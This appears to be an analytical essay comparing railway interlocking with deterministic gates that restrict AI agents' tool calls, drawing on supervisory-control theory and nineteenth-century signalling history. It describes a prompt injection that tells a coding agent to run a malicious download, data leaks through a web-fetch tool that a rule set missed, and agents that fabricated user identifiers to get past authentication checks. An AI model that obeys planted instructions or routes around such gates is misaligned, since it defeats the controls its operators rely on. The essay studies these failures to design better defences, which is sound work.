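# Restricting an AI agent to pre-approved actions: evidence from railway interlocking and from tests on agents

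## How an interlocking works, and what the same idea means for an AI agent

An interlocking is the part of a railway's signalling that stops a signaller from setting points and signals in unsafe combinations. Points are the movable rails that send a train to one track or another (called switches in North America). The first interlockings, built in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, were frames of steel bars that jammed a lever when pulling it would have been dangerous. Later ones use electrical relays, and most of those built since the late 1980s are computers. The principle has hardly changed. The controls in the signal box cannot produce a dangerous setting, whether the signaller is careful, exhausted or malicious.

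Engineers have begun to put a similar mechanism around AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that its output can issue a refund, delete a file or send an email. A program with fixed rules sits between the model and that software and blocks any action the rules do not permit.

The value of such a restriction depends on whether it removes whole classes of hazard or only makes them rarer, how much useful work it also prevents, and whether it lasts once users and managers start asking for exceptions. Railways have long records on all three, including accident and traffic records from the decades when interlocking was new, calculations of how much the locking reduces the number of trains per hour, and inquiries into accidents where the signalling failed or staff overrode it. The evidence on agents is newer, and consists of controlled experiments with restricted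 and unrestricted agents and observation of how people set permissions at work. Mathematical proofs help establish what a restriction can guarantee, and formal audits, in which software searches real rule sets for mistakes, help show whether people write the rules correctly.

### Points, signals and routes

Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, write that all railway signalling must prevent collisions and derailments. In a collision, a train occupies the same space as another train or, at a level crossing, a road vehicle. A derailment can happen when a set of points moves underneath a train, so that the front wheels take one track and the rear wheels another.

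As Pachl (2021) explains in *Railway Signalling Principles*, a train generally needs more distance to stop than the driver can see ahead. By the time a driver could check the points by eye, it would be too late to brake. The driver therefore relies on signals beside the track. A signal at danger means stop, and a clear signal means proceed.

A signaller requests a route, which is a defined path from one signal to the next, with the positions of every set of points it needs. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes how the interlocking at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes, handles a request. The interlocking first checks that no other route has reserved the same points or track. It then commands the points to their positions and compares the position each point machine reports with the position commanded. If they disagree, the signal stays at danger.

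An interlocking enforces three rules. Conflicting routes, on which simultaneous movements could collide, may not be set together. The points must be confirmed to be in position before the signal clears, and they must stay there while a train approaches or passes. Pachl's list of conditions for a safe route adds that the track ahead must be empty and that something must protect the route from vehicles straying in from the side.

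"Proved" here means that the position of the points themselves has been checked, not just that of the signaller's lever, which can move while the points stick halfway. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the control circuit of a power-operated signal to run through a contact worked by the points or by their locking mechanism.

### The smallest example

Suppose a main line and a branch merge into a single track at one set of points. The points connect the main line to the single track in their normal position and the branch in their reverse position. Signal A governs trains from the main line and requires the points to be normal, while signal B governs trains from the branch and requires them to be reverse. The points and the two signals each have a lever with two positions, which gives eight combinations.

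| Points | Signal A | Signal B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Danger | Danger | Safe: no train may move |
| Normal | Clear | Danger | Safe: a main-line train has the right path |
| Normal | Danger | Clear | Removed: a branch train runs onto points set against it |
| Normal | Clear | Clear | Removed: two trains head for one track, and the points are wrong for B |
| Reverse | Danger | Danger | Safe: no train may move |
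| Reverse | Clear | Danger | Removed: a main-line train runs onto points set against it |
| Reverse | Danger | Clear | Safe: a branch train has the right path |
| Reverse | Clear | Clear | Removed: two trains head for one track, and the points are wrong for A |

Two rules remove all four dangerous combinations. Signal A can clear only when the points are normal, and signal B can clear only when they are reverse. No separate rule is needed against clearing both signals at once, because the points cannot be in both positions. Pachl notes that routes needing opposite positions of the same points always lock each other out this way.

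The rules also impose an order on lever movements. To follow a main-line train with a branch train, the signaller must put A back to danger, then move the points, then clear B. Of the twelve possible single-lever movements from the four safe combinations, the locking blocks six. Accordingly, the American legal definition of an interlocking requires that the movements of signals and other appliances "must succeed each other in proper sequence".

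Real stations have too many combinations of points and signals to list. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) describes Braine-l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station with 12 sets of points and 12 signals. Even if each signal could show only stop or proceed, there would be 2²⁴ combinations, nearly 17 million. Engineers therefore work from a control table, which lists for each route what must be true before its signal may show proceed and what is then locked.

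A designer has to fill in that table and can leave something out. Pachl gives the table for a small junction with five sets of points and twelve routes. Two of the routes run over the same track in opposite directions and need the same four sets of points in the same positions. Locking the points therefore doesn't prevent both routes from being set at once, so the table needs a separate entry for this conflict. If the designer forgot that entry, two trains could meet head-on even though all the points were correctly set and locked.

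### Holding the points for a moving train

The eight combinations don't account for trains or time, so a sequence of safe combinations can still lead to an accident. Suppose the signaller clears A, a train approaches at speed, and the signaller then changes plan, puts A back to danger and moves the points. Every combination along the way is in the safe half of the table, but the train can't stop in time and runs onto points that are set against it or moving under its wheels.

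Approach locking closes this gap by holding a route after its signal returns to danger, until an approaching train has had time to stop. According to Transport for NSW's *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, the locking can also be released on proof that the train is no longer approaching, for instance because it has already passed the signal. In that case, route locking holds the route's points in place while the train is on it. Pachl writes that railways that follow German principles skip the approach stage and lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, whether or not a train is near.

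With sectional release, the interlocking frees each part of a route as the train clears it, so other trains can use that track before the last carriage has left the whole route. Each section must be longer than the widest gap between adjacent axles, or it could register as empty while a carriage straddled it.

All these locks depend on detecting where the trains are, which requires equipment that can break. The usual detector is the track circuit, an electric current fed through the rails. A train's axles short-circuit the current, so the receiver at the far end gets nothing and the section counts as occupied. A cut wire has the same effect. A system is fail-safe if an expected fault puts it in its restrictive state, which here is a red signal. Engineers call such a fault a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves the system less restrictive than it should be. This can happen with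 track circuits when heavy rust on the rails prevents a train from being detected. Most railways therefore require a minimum amount of traffic over each track circuit, typically one movement a day, to keep the rails clean.

### Requesting and granting

These rules don't determine which train should go first or whether a route makes sense. In *interlocking scope limit*, a forum post for engineers working on a common data format for railways, Janssen (2016) points out that a signaller or control system can call a set of routes that ends in total gridlock. The interlocking allows this because stopped trains are safe.

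Engineers deliberately keep the interlocking small, largely to limit cost. Every function inside it has to meet the strictest grade on the scale they use for safety functions, so they leave everything else to the control layer, where mistakes do less harm. The control layer may request the wrong route, but the interlocking must be right when it grants or refuses the request, which is feasible only because its task is narrow and its rules are fixed.

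The requesting side can even be a machine that nobody fully understands. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2025), the digitalisation programme of the German railways, is developing a traffic management system that chooses routes, speeds, stopping points and times for all trains in an area. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *capacity and traffic management system*, it is due to start operating around Stuttgart in 2029. The programme does not treat the planner as safety-critical. A separate system, which operates the interlockings, is responsible for preventing collisions. A bad plan from the AI should therefore cause delays and nothing worse, though there will be no operating record to confirm this before 2029.

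An interlocking grants permission to move by controlling what the signals show, but drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red one, as Iliasov and colleagues acknowledge. Signalling also can't fully protect some movements, such as coupling two trains together, so these rely on staff competence.

A release is any authorised means of overriding a lock. Railways need releases because equipment sometimes fails to free a route after the train has gone, and the junction would otherwise stay shut. Pachl describes two safeguards on their use, a compulsory delay or a special command procedure with automatic recording.

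### An agent in the same terms

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state, and repeats until the task is finished. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something, such as run a command. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can carry out in the world, which may be far smaller than the set it can propose in text.

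A gate is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. The model corresponds to the signaller, and the gate to the interlocking. The survey describes the model similarly from a computer security perspective, as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything runs. A second AI model that judges whether an action looks acceptable is not a gate in this sense, even if it sits in the same place, because its verdicts do not follow fixed rules.

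The case for a gate is clearest with prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. In the survey's example, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular software project, but an attacker has added a line to the project's description telling the AI to download and run a malicious file. The model may well try to do so, but if the rules forbid downloads from unknown addresses, the gate blocks the download.

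A gate's specification is its set of rules, written in a form that a machine can check. Conformance is the share of tasks in which an agent broke no specification. This number is useful, but it only covers rules that someone wrote, so forgetting an entry in the control table would not lower it.

A gate is stronger than an interlocking in one respect, because a refused tool call never reaches the tool, whereas a driver can pass a red signal. Gating an agent is harder in two other respects. Points have only two positions, but a computer command can be written in endless forms, many of them equivalent. Also, a train is safe once it has stopped, while an agent stopped halfway through a transfer may leave money taken from one account and not yet paid into another. Fail-safe design needs a safe state to fall back on, so for some tasks someone has to create one.

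The system also still relies on the model to act correctly within what the gate permits. If the rules allow refunds, a refund to the wrong customer goes through. The survey lists the model's weights, the numbers set by training, among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. This separation is less complete than the railway's, and the same is probably true of most agents today.

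### Four ways to restrict an agent

A shop gives its customer-service agent three tools: one looks up an order, one verifies the customer's identity, and one issues a refund. If the agent makes three calls in any order, with repeats allowed, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences, and 19 of them contain a refund.

The bluntest restriction is to leave a tool out. Without the refund tool, 8 sequences remain and the agent cannot issue any refund, even one the shop owes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. This works only if no other tool can do the same thing. Anthropic's documentation warns that limiting the agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites does not block the rest of the network if the agent can still run commands, because ordinary download commands can reach any address.

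A designer can instead keep the tool and limit its arguments, the details that go with each call. Capping each refund at 100 dollars still allows all 27 sequences but blocks larger refunds. Text is harder to check than a number, and Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain command arguments fragile. A pattern meant to confine downloads to one website fails to match if the command puts an option before the address, uses https instead of http, or stores the address in a variable.

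Such a miss can be dangerous when a rule lists what is forbidden, because the unfamiliar form gets past it. If the rule instead lists what is allowed, an unfamiliar form normally leads to a question for the user, which is a nuisance but a right-side failure. An interlocking works entirely by listing what is allowed, since every signal stays at danger until its conditions hold. Even this kind of rule can allow something dangerous if it is too broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with a certain program's name also allows any deletion that program can be told to perform.

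Permission can also depend on what has already happened. If a refund requires an earlier identity check, 14 of the 27 sequences remain, and 6 of those include a refund. The rule blocks only unverified refunds. It corresponds to approach and route locking, and to enforce it the gate must keep a record of earlier actions. That record should hold the verification tool's response, not the model's statement that it has verified the customer, just as a signal circuit runs through the points rather than the lever. An agent that verifies once and then refunds 100 dollars twice can stay within a cap on single calls, but a gate that keeps a record can detect the second refund.

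Permissions can also become outdated. *The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, an undated personal essay, argues from the railway that an action approved at one moment may not be safe later, so it should be checked when it is executed. The essay offers an analogy and no data, but the approaching train illustrates the same point. In Claude Code, a developer can attach custom checks, called hooks, that run before each tool call. Anthropic sensibly lets a hook block a call outright but does not let a hook's approval override other rules that deny the call or require asking the user.

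The strictest option is to fix the whole plan in advance as look up, verify, refund, which leaves one sequence out of 27. A planted instruction in a customer's message then cannot add a step or change the order, although it may still influence the details if, for example, the plan takes the order number from that message. However, if the lookup shows that the parcel is only a day late, the agent cannot offer anything other than a refund unless the author of the plan foresaw the case.

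An instruction in the prompt differs from all four because it doesn't make any sequence impossible. If the shop writes "never issue a refund before verifying the customer" in the text that the model reads before each conversation, all 27 sequences can still happen. A good model may make the 13 forbidden ones very rare, and that may be enough for many purposes. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, and a prompt injection tries to change how the model behaves. Dehghantanha's survey advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Anthropic likewise says that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the permission rules, which Claude Code itself enforces, determine what it can do.

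Those rules have releases too. When Claude Code asks a user to approve a command, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again, which for many commands saves a rule for future sessions. A separate mode skips all permission prompts, but Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can do no damage.

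## What can be proved about a restricted set of actions

A person can check the eight combinations at the small junction by hand, but can't list everything a language model might output. A useful guarantee about an agent therefore has to hold for any output. Computer scientists and control engineers worked out which guarantees of this kind are possible long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several papers applied their results to tool calls.

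### Rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, such as "no refund before an identity check". It cannot enforce liveness properties, which are rules that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer with a valid claim gets a refund".

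The monitor can base its decisions only on the steps so far. If a run is going to break the rule, the monitor must intervene after some finite number of steps. It can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program may halt before that step. So every run that breaks an enforceable rule must reach a point after which no continuation is acceptable. More exactly, a rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is some step i such that every run beginning with the first i steps of σ also violates P.

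A liveness property has no such point. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come on the next step, so the monitor never has a reason to stop the agent. Stopping it would only ensure that the refund never came. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still avoid delivering by taking no action.

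Agents' tool calls are slightly harder to enforce rules on because many of them are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can delay actions could enforce this rule by queuing the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or refuse each call immediately can't get the money back if it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to confirm.

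A monitor also can't enforce a safety property unless it can prevent the bad step. "No user waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because the sixty-first second of waiting is a definite bad event, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider adds that every relevant step must pass through the monitor and that the program must be unable to tamper with it.

A monitor cannot enforce some other rules because they concern more than one run. For example, an email leaks a secret if a different secret would have led to a different email, but the monitor observes only the current run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this limit to AI agents, whose guardrails are monitors in Schneider's sense. Schneider notes that the usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behaviour. One of his example rules forbids a program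 to send messages after it has read a file.

### Counting what a lock leaves

Suppose an agent has five tools and takes four steps, which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. One tool reads private data (R) and another sends messages outside (S). Schneider's rule forbids S at any point after R. We can count the sequences the rule allows by grouping them by the step at which R first occurs. Before that step the agent may use any tool except R, and after it any tool except S, so it has four choices at every other step.

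| First read | Choices at the four steps | Permitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 256 |
| Step 1 | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 |
| Step 2 | 4 × 1 × 4 × 4 | 64 |
| Step 3 | 4 × 4 × 1 × 4 | 64 |
| Step 4 | 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 | 64 |
| Total | | 512 |

The lock removes 113 sequences and keeps 512, or 82%. Banning S outright leaves four tools and 4⁴ = 256 sequences, or 41%. The ban removes all 369 sequences that include a send, while the lock removes only the 113 in which a message could carry what the agent has read. To enforce the lock, the gate only has to record whether a read has happened yet.

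A lock that depends on history restricts an agent less than a ban because it blocks the action only in the circumstances that make it dangerous. Over n steps, the lock allows 1 + n/4 times as many sequences of actions as the ban, so the advantage grows with the length of the task. At 20 steps the lock allows six times as many, although this is still only about 7% of all sequences, compared with about 1% for the ban.

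These percentages count permitted sequences, so they are a poor measure of how much useful work an agent can still do. An assistant whose whole job is to read a customer's file and then write to the customer would keep 82% of its sequences but could not do that job. A research assistant that sends its enquiries before consulting private notes could still do all its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which blocking actions raised task success.

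Schneider points out that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a gate that refuses every call satisfies all safety properties. Safety alone therefore gives no reason to prefer an interlock to a total ban, and a designer needs a way to specify the most permissive gate that is still safe.

### The least restrictive supervisor

In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham posed this problem for systems that move in discrete steps, such as factories, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. Their theory, supervisory control, divides events into those a supervisor can prevent and those it can't. For example, it can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Given a model of the system and a description of acceptable behaviour, the supervisor disables preventable events where necessary to keep the system within that description. Disabling every preventable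 event would often solve the problem trivially, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that disables as little as possible.

If any safe supervisor exists, there is exactly one that is least restrictive. Any two safe supervisors can be combined into one that permits every history either of them permits. The combination is also safe, because whichever supervisor permitted the history so far already allowed for any unpreventable event that could come next. Combining all the safe supervisors gives the least restrictive one. The argument fails if the supervisor can't observe every event, because it may not be able to tell which of two histories has occurred. In that case, according to Wonham and colleagues, there may be no single least restrictive supervisor. This limit applies to a gate that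 can't observe what a script did while it ran.

Approach locking follows directly from the theory. The interlocking can't stop an approaching train from running past the signal, so it has to block movement of the points, the last step it can prevent before that happens.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, found the same need in software. Their example is an agent that tests a new version of a program, scans it for security problems, obtains a human approval and deploys it. They treat tool results and human decisions as events the supervisor can't prevent. Each approval is a token that one deployment uses up, so no injected instruction can get the agent to use it twice. They computed the safe supervisor and found that it needed a step it could still refuse after the rollout had started. Otherwise, if an incident froze all releases during the rollout, the new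 version would still go live. Splitting the rollout into two phases provides that step.

A safe supervisor can still leave a transfer stuck halfway. For example, the agent may be free to withdraw the money but need an approval to deposit it, and the approval may expire in between. Supervisory control therefore adds a non-blocking condition, which requires that some permitted sequence lead to a finished task from every situation the supervisor lets the system reach. A non-blocking supervisor would allow the withdrawal only if the agent could still complete or reverse the transfer after the approval had expired. An ordinary interlocking has no such condition, so a signaller can set routes that end in gridlock.

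The non-blocking condition is weaker than liveness because it guarantees only that the agent can finish, not that it will. It also becomes harder to maintain as rules accumulate. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all their safety rules. But Wonham and colleagues explain that supervisors designed separately can block one another, and ruling this out requires considering the whole system at once. Ten machines with five states each already have nearly 10 million joint states. A company can therefore keep adding sensible rules to its agent's gate without losing the safety it had, but the rules may eventually leave the agent no way to complete its work.

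The classical theory doesn't account for agents retrying failed requests. An agent whose request fails gets an error message and may try again, and each attempt takes another run of the model. Gu and Zhu prove that, because of these retries, the least restrictive supervisor can hinder an agent arbitrarily more than a stricter one. In their release example, the tests and the security scan may run in either order. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment too early, but only once the tests are done. If the probability that it does so is above 43/60, or about 72%, making it run the scan first saves effort overall. A wrong estimate of that probability can waste effort but can't make the system unsafe, because the stricter supervisor only removes options.

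In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and called it shielding. A shield removes unsafe actions from the program's choices or replaces them with safe ones, so the program never carries out the unsafe actions the shield covers, even while learning. Ray points out that shielding relies on two assumptions, that a program can reliably check whether a state is safe and that a simplified formal model captures the world. Both are reasonable for a small machine but much less so for an email inbox.

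### A guarantee for any model output

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state the guarantee for language models in its simplest form in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. Their gate has a finite list of action types, rules for the type of each argument, and a function that allows or denies each proposed action, taking into account facts such as who the user is. A separate trusted program turns each allowed proposal into a tool call. Their theorem is that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the function denies. It holds if the function is deterministic and correct, contains no language model, and checks every action.

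If every action has to pass the gate, and the gate passes only allowed actions, then only allowed actions happen. This theorem is true almost by definition, but it is useful because it assumes nothing about the model. It holds even if an attacker has taken over the model completely, and it would hold for next year's model behind the same gate without new tests. Tests of a model's own behaviour cover only the inputs the testers tried.

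Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training alone can't provide such a guarantee. Trusted instructions and an attacker's text reach the model in a single stream, and the markers that identify trusted instructions are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Their proof is only a sketch, and it shows that an attack can succeed but not how often. They acknowledge that it doesn't mean every deployed agent will be compromised.

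The function must also be able to determine the facts that the rules depend on. Ray describes an assistant with three rules: a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, no messages after the user revokes access, and no personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can check the first two exactly by tracking each recipient's daily total and recording the revocation. The third requires a classifier to decide whether a text contains personal data, and classifiers make mistakes. The gate can then guarantee only that it acts on the classifier's output.

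Safety engineers rank measures against a hazard by how much they depend on people and equipment continuing to work properly. The best measure is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, then physical or technical barriers, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. An instruction in an agent's prompt resembles a procedure, while a gate is a barrier. An interlocking is also a barrier, because the tracks still meet and trains could collide if the locking failed. A flyover that carries one line over the other would eliminate the hazard. The closest equivalent for an agent is to withhold a tool and its passwords, provided no other tool can do the same thing. A gate makes a forbidden action impossible for the model, but the hazard remains, and the protection lasts only as long as the gate works.

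### Harm within the permitted actions

Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to authorisation. Their gate doesn't stop someone who is allowed to send emails from sending harmful ones. It would still be working as designed if the shop's agent told a customer, in a permitted email, that a toy was safe for babies when it wasn't. Gu and Zhu likewise exclude secrets hidden in the arguments of a permitted call.

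Defenders of gates have two replies. One is to restrict each action's arguments to narrow types. Instead of writing free text, the agent chooses a template and fills in an order number and a date. It can still pick the wrong template, but it can't make up a claim about a toy. The other is to track where data came from. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, each piece of data carries a label such as "confidential", and the gate blocks confidential data from being put into an email unless a separate, recorded step has declassified it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such rules to data that has passed through several steps and agents.

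Data-flow rules are better at protecting secrets than at preventing lies. A label can record that a sentence draws on a confidential file, but an agent can write a false sentence using only public information. Narrow types help against lies, but only by taking most of the writing away from the agent, and a complaint that fits no template then has to go to a person. Labels can also spread to so much material that the gate blocks ordinary work. Bhattarai and Vu's remedy is more declassification, which is a release in the railway sense and brings the same temptation to use it routinely.

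Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, but can't be certain about sequences of thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal. He proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own, and raising the limit gradually as shorter sequences prove to have very low risk. This is prudent, but it works only if one more step adds little risk, which isn't true of the final transfer that empties an account. A lock like the one on R and S blocks exactly the dangerous combination, provided the designer has thought of it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably ensures the safety of whole tasks at scale.

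An early proposal restricted results instead of actions. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), TurnTrout suggested giving an agent a whitelist of permitted changes to objects and penalising it for any others. A robot sent to move a box would then lose points if a vase broke on the way. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist completed every level without side effects, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases.

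A whitelist of changes is attractive because it covers harm by any route, including routes that nobody foresaw. But it only penalises unlisted changes, so a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty, and TurnTrout listed deeper problems. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves the object a hard drive, so the agent would incur no penalty. An agent penalised for every unlisted change might also prevent people from making such changes. And if it came to represent a floor as many separate tiles, removing a tile might no longer count as breaking the floor. Osogami objects to state-based methods in general because the relevant states of an open environment are hard to define or observe, whereas developers know the set of actions when they build the agent. This is a good reason to restrict actions, but the rule-writer must still work out what each action can lead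 to.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A list of actions can understate what an agent can do. Dehghantanha's survey counts running code and shell commands among the common tools of agents. A command shell is a program that carries out typed instructions, and it may appear on a gate's list as the single action "run a command". But that action takes a program as its argument, and the agent can write any program.

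A rule can cover infinitely many possible arguments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) allows for infinite sets of events because the fields of a tool call can take unlimited values. A cap on refunds, for example, covers every possible amount with a single comparison. A command is harder to check because its effects depend on what the program does, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. Bhattarai and Vu concede this point, and the objection they take most seriously is that gate design is intractable.

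The lock on reading and sending also fails if the agent has a shell, because a single command can read a private file and send it to a stranger. To prevent this, the gate would have to block even the first command. Unless the gate can limit what commands do, its designer must either ban the shell or give up the guarantee.

The standard reply is to split the broad tool into narrow ones, such as "run the tests", "list this folder" and "save a new version". Bhattarai and Vu argue that the list of tools can grow to cover any legitimate use but can't include unbounded, free-form execution, and they consider this restriction an advantage. They are probably right for a customer-service agent. But a programming agent is useful largely because it can run commands nobody listed in advance, so the restriction is a serious loss for it.

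Restricting the agent's surroundings limits it less, because it can still choose its commands freely. An operator can run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated machine without a network connection, which Gu and Zhu take as a prerequisite for their method. The shell can then read private files but not send them, so the gate can treat every command as an R. If sending remains a separate tool, the lock works again.

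### Wrong rules and an agent that finds the gaps

All these proofs take the rules as given. Schneider warns that his ban on sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and that some ways may be buried deep in the system. Suppose one of the agent's other three tools fetches web pages. The agent can put private data into the address it requests, so fetching a page is also a way to send. Of the 512 sequences that the lock permits, 81 include a fetch after a read, even though the gate enforces its specification perfectly.

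Both the rules and the model of the world can be wrong. Gu and Zhu's guarantee holds for a running system only if their model represents that system accurately and no action or event bypasses the gate. An interlocking similarly depends on its track circuits to detect every train, but rust can prevent them from doing so.

Software can look for some of these mistakes, and formal audits find errors in real rule sets. Ray shows that simple rules are easier to audit. An algorithm can always tell whether a policy is trivial for a class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending caps, whereas no algorithm can do so in every case if the rules use two counters that can also go down. But an audit can't reveal that fetching a page is a way of sending information unless somebody has included that fact in the model.

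Railways face the same difficulty in a milder form. A station has a fixed number of points, signals and track sections. Surveyors have measured them, and engineers can compare every line of the control table with the station plan. No such plan exists for the websites, files and other programs an agent may deal with.

The more important difference is that a signaller doesn't search for gaps in the locking. If the designer of a control table forgets that two routes run over the same track in opposite directions, the mistake may do no harm for years, until someone happens to set both routes at once. An attacker may look for that kind of omission in an agent's restrictions, and the model may find it unprompted while trying to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and that found other unsafe paths after a gate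 blocked the direct one.

The proofs still hold under this pressure because they cover every sequence of proposals, but mistakes in the rules become more dangerous. An agent choosing at random among the 512 permitted sequences would leak data through the forgotten web tool about 16% of the time, while an agent trying to leak the data could do so every time.

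## Accident and traffic records from the first decades of interlocking

A proof can show that a lock blocks certain settings, but it can't show how often signallers would have chosen them or how many trains a locked station can handle. Records from nineteenth-century Britain provide evidence on both. British railway companies fitted interlocking one junction at a time over several decades, while government inspectors investigated accidents and published the causes. Most American companies did not use interlocking, so contemporaries could make rough comparisons between the two countries.

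### The first interlockings

At first, railway policemen, the forerunners of signallers, walked to each signal and set of points to work them by hand. *First Principles of Railway Signalling*, an early-twentieth-century textbook by Byles, describes a policeman at Watford who in about 1846 used a wire to work a signal from his hut. Companies then began grouping levers in one place. This saved labour, but a man in a hurry could now clear a signal, intending to set the points afterwards, and then forget them. The Railroad Gazette's *A Historical Sketch of Railroad Signaling* (1894) attributes many fatal collisions to conflicting settings made from such central positions.

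Writers disagree about which installation was the first interlocking, mainly because they define the term differently. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, a paper for the Institution of Civil Engineers, Rapier (1874) calls points and signals merely "connected" if they are coupled to move together. He calls them interlocked if the signal can't begin to clear until the points have finished moving, and the points can't begin to move until every signal concerned is fully back at danger.

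In 1843, an engineer named Gregory ran the chains from all the signals at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London to a frame of foot stirrups. Pressing one stirrup blocked the stirrups of conflicting signals. The switchman worked the points by hand from the same platform, and nothing linked the points to the signals. Gregory's frame prevented the switchman from clearing two conflicting signals at once, but not from clearing a signal when the points were set wrongly.

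Rapier credits East Retford with the first true interlocking, in 1852. Someone there had signalled a train to start while the points in front of it were still open. The remedy was a flat bar with a single hole, attached to the points, that slid past the foot of the signal post. The rod that cleared the signal could pass through the hole only when the points were set for the main line. While the rod was in the hole, it held the bar, and therefore the points, in place.

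John Saxby's 1856 patent covered working a junction's points and signals simultaneously, and Byles counts a frame installed at Bricklayers Arms that year as the first. By Rapier's definition, simultaneous working is only connection, not interlocking, and it was known that the signal sometimes moved when the points did not. The first frame that locked the signals of a whole junction against its points was probably the one Stevens and Sons built at Willesden in 1859, after Colonel Yolland, a government inspector, suggested the locking. It left out the distant signals, which give drivers early warning of the signal at the junction.

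### The companies' objections

The Board of Trade, which employed the inspectors, could refuse to let a new line open, and it used this power to insist on interlocking. It had no such power over lines already in use. In 1866 the Midland Railway formally protested that it was complying against its own convictions. Its manager, Allport, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that he still "entirely" dissented from the inspectors' views. In an 1873 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson quoted Allport's evidence and asked the government to take powers of compulsion.

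Selwin-Ibbetson thought the companies' real objection was expense. Rapier estimated what it would cost fourteen railways to adopt interlocking together with block working, which allows only one train at a time on each length of line. Installation would cost about £250 a mile, or 0.6% of what the railways had cost to build. Extra signalmen, maintenance and interest would add nearly £100 a mile each year, about 2.2% of receipts. Rapier believed the two systems would have prevented more than half of recent accidents, so he deducted half of the companies' accident losses, which brought the annual cost down to 0.8% of receipts. He had designed interlocking apparatus himself, and he guessed at a large part of those losses, but even the 2.2% before the deduction is modest.

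The companies also complained, with some basis, that the machinery was too complicated and delicate. In the early frames the locks sat far down the lever, below the floor, so a signalman who pulled hard had enough leverage to break them. Wear opened gaps between the locks and the levers, so the levers were often imperfectly locked. Makers solved this by moving the locking to the catch handle, which a signalman had to squeeze before he could move the lever. The locking then acted before he could put his weight on the lever.

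Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner who urged Americans in an 1879 book to adopt interlocking, replied that locomotives were complicated too, and that all that mattered was whether interlocking worked. He said that in practice the rods did not break and the wires did not go out of order. That may have been true of the frames he admired in London, but Rapier's account of earlier frames is less favorable.

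A third objection was that staff who relied on safety devices would grow careless. Captain Tyler, the best known of the inspectors, conceded that some might, but held that the risk was much greater without the devices. He argued that men who lack proper equipment have to take chances to get their work done. They get used to taking chances, and it becomes harder to make them obey rules that they can't always follow. In his view, proper equipment made stricter discipline possible. Adams added that British companies, on the theory that a comfortable driver would fall asleep, had for years refused to shelter engine drivers from the weather, and that the drivers drank to keep going.

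Tyler claimed that most mistakes happened where the equipment was missing, but he gave no counts. The claim is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a great many places lacked the equipment in the early 1870s. Still, his argument was better for interlocking than for most safety devices, because even a careless signalman can't set up a conflict at a complete frame. His carelessness matters only in what the frame doesn't cover. Tyler recorded one such case in 1870, when a signalman put a signal back to danger and moved the points in front of an approaching train. Makers then added an early form of route locking.

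### Returns, Armagh and compulsion

Parliament hesitated to compel the companies because it did not want to take over responsibility for their safety. Ministers argued that if the government ordered particular equipment, a company could blame the government after an accident. According to Hansard, Viscount Bury made the same case in the House of Lords in 1877 and warned that making any one device compulsory would stop companies from improving on it.

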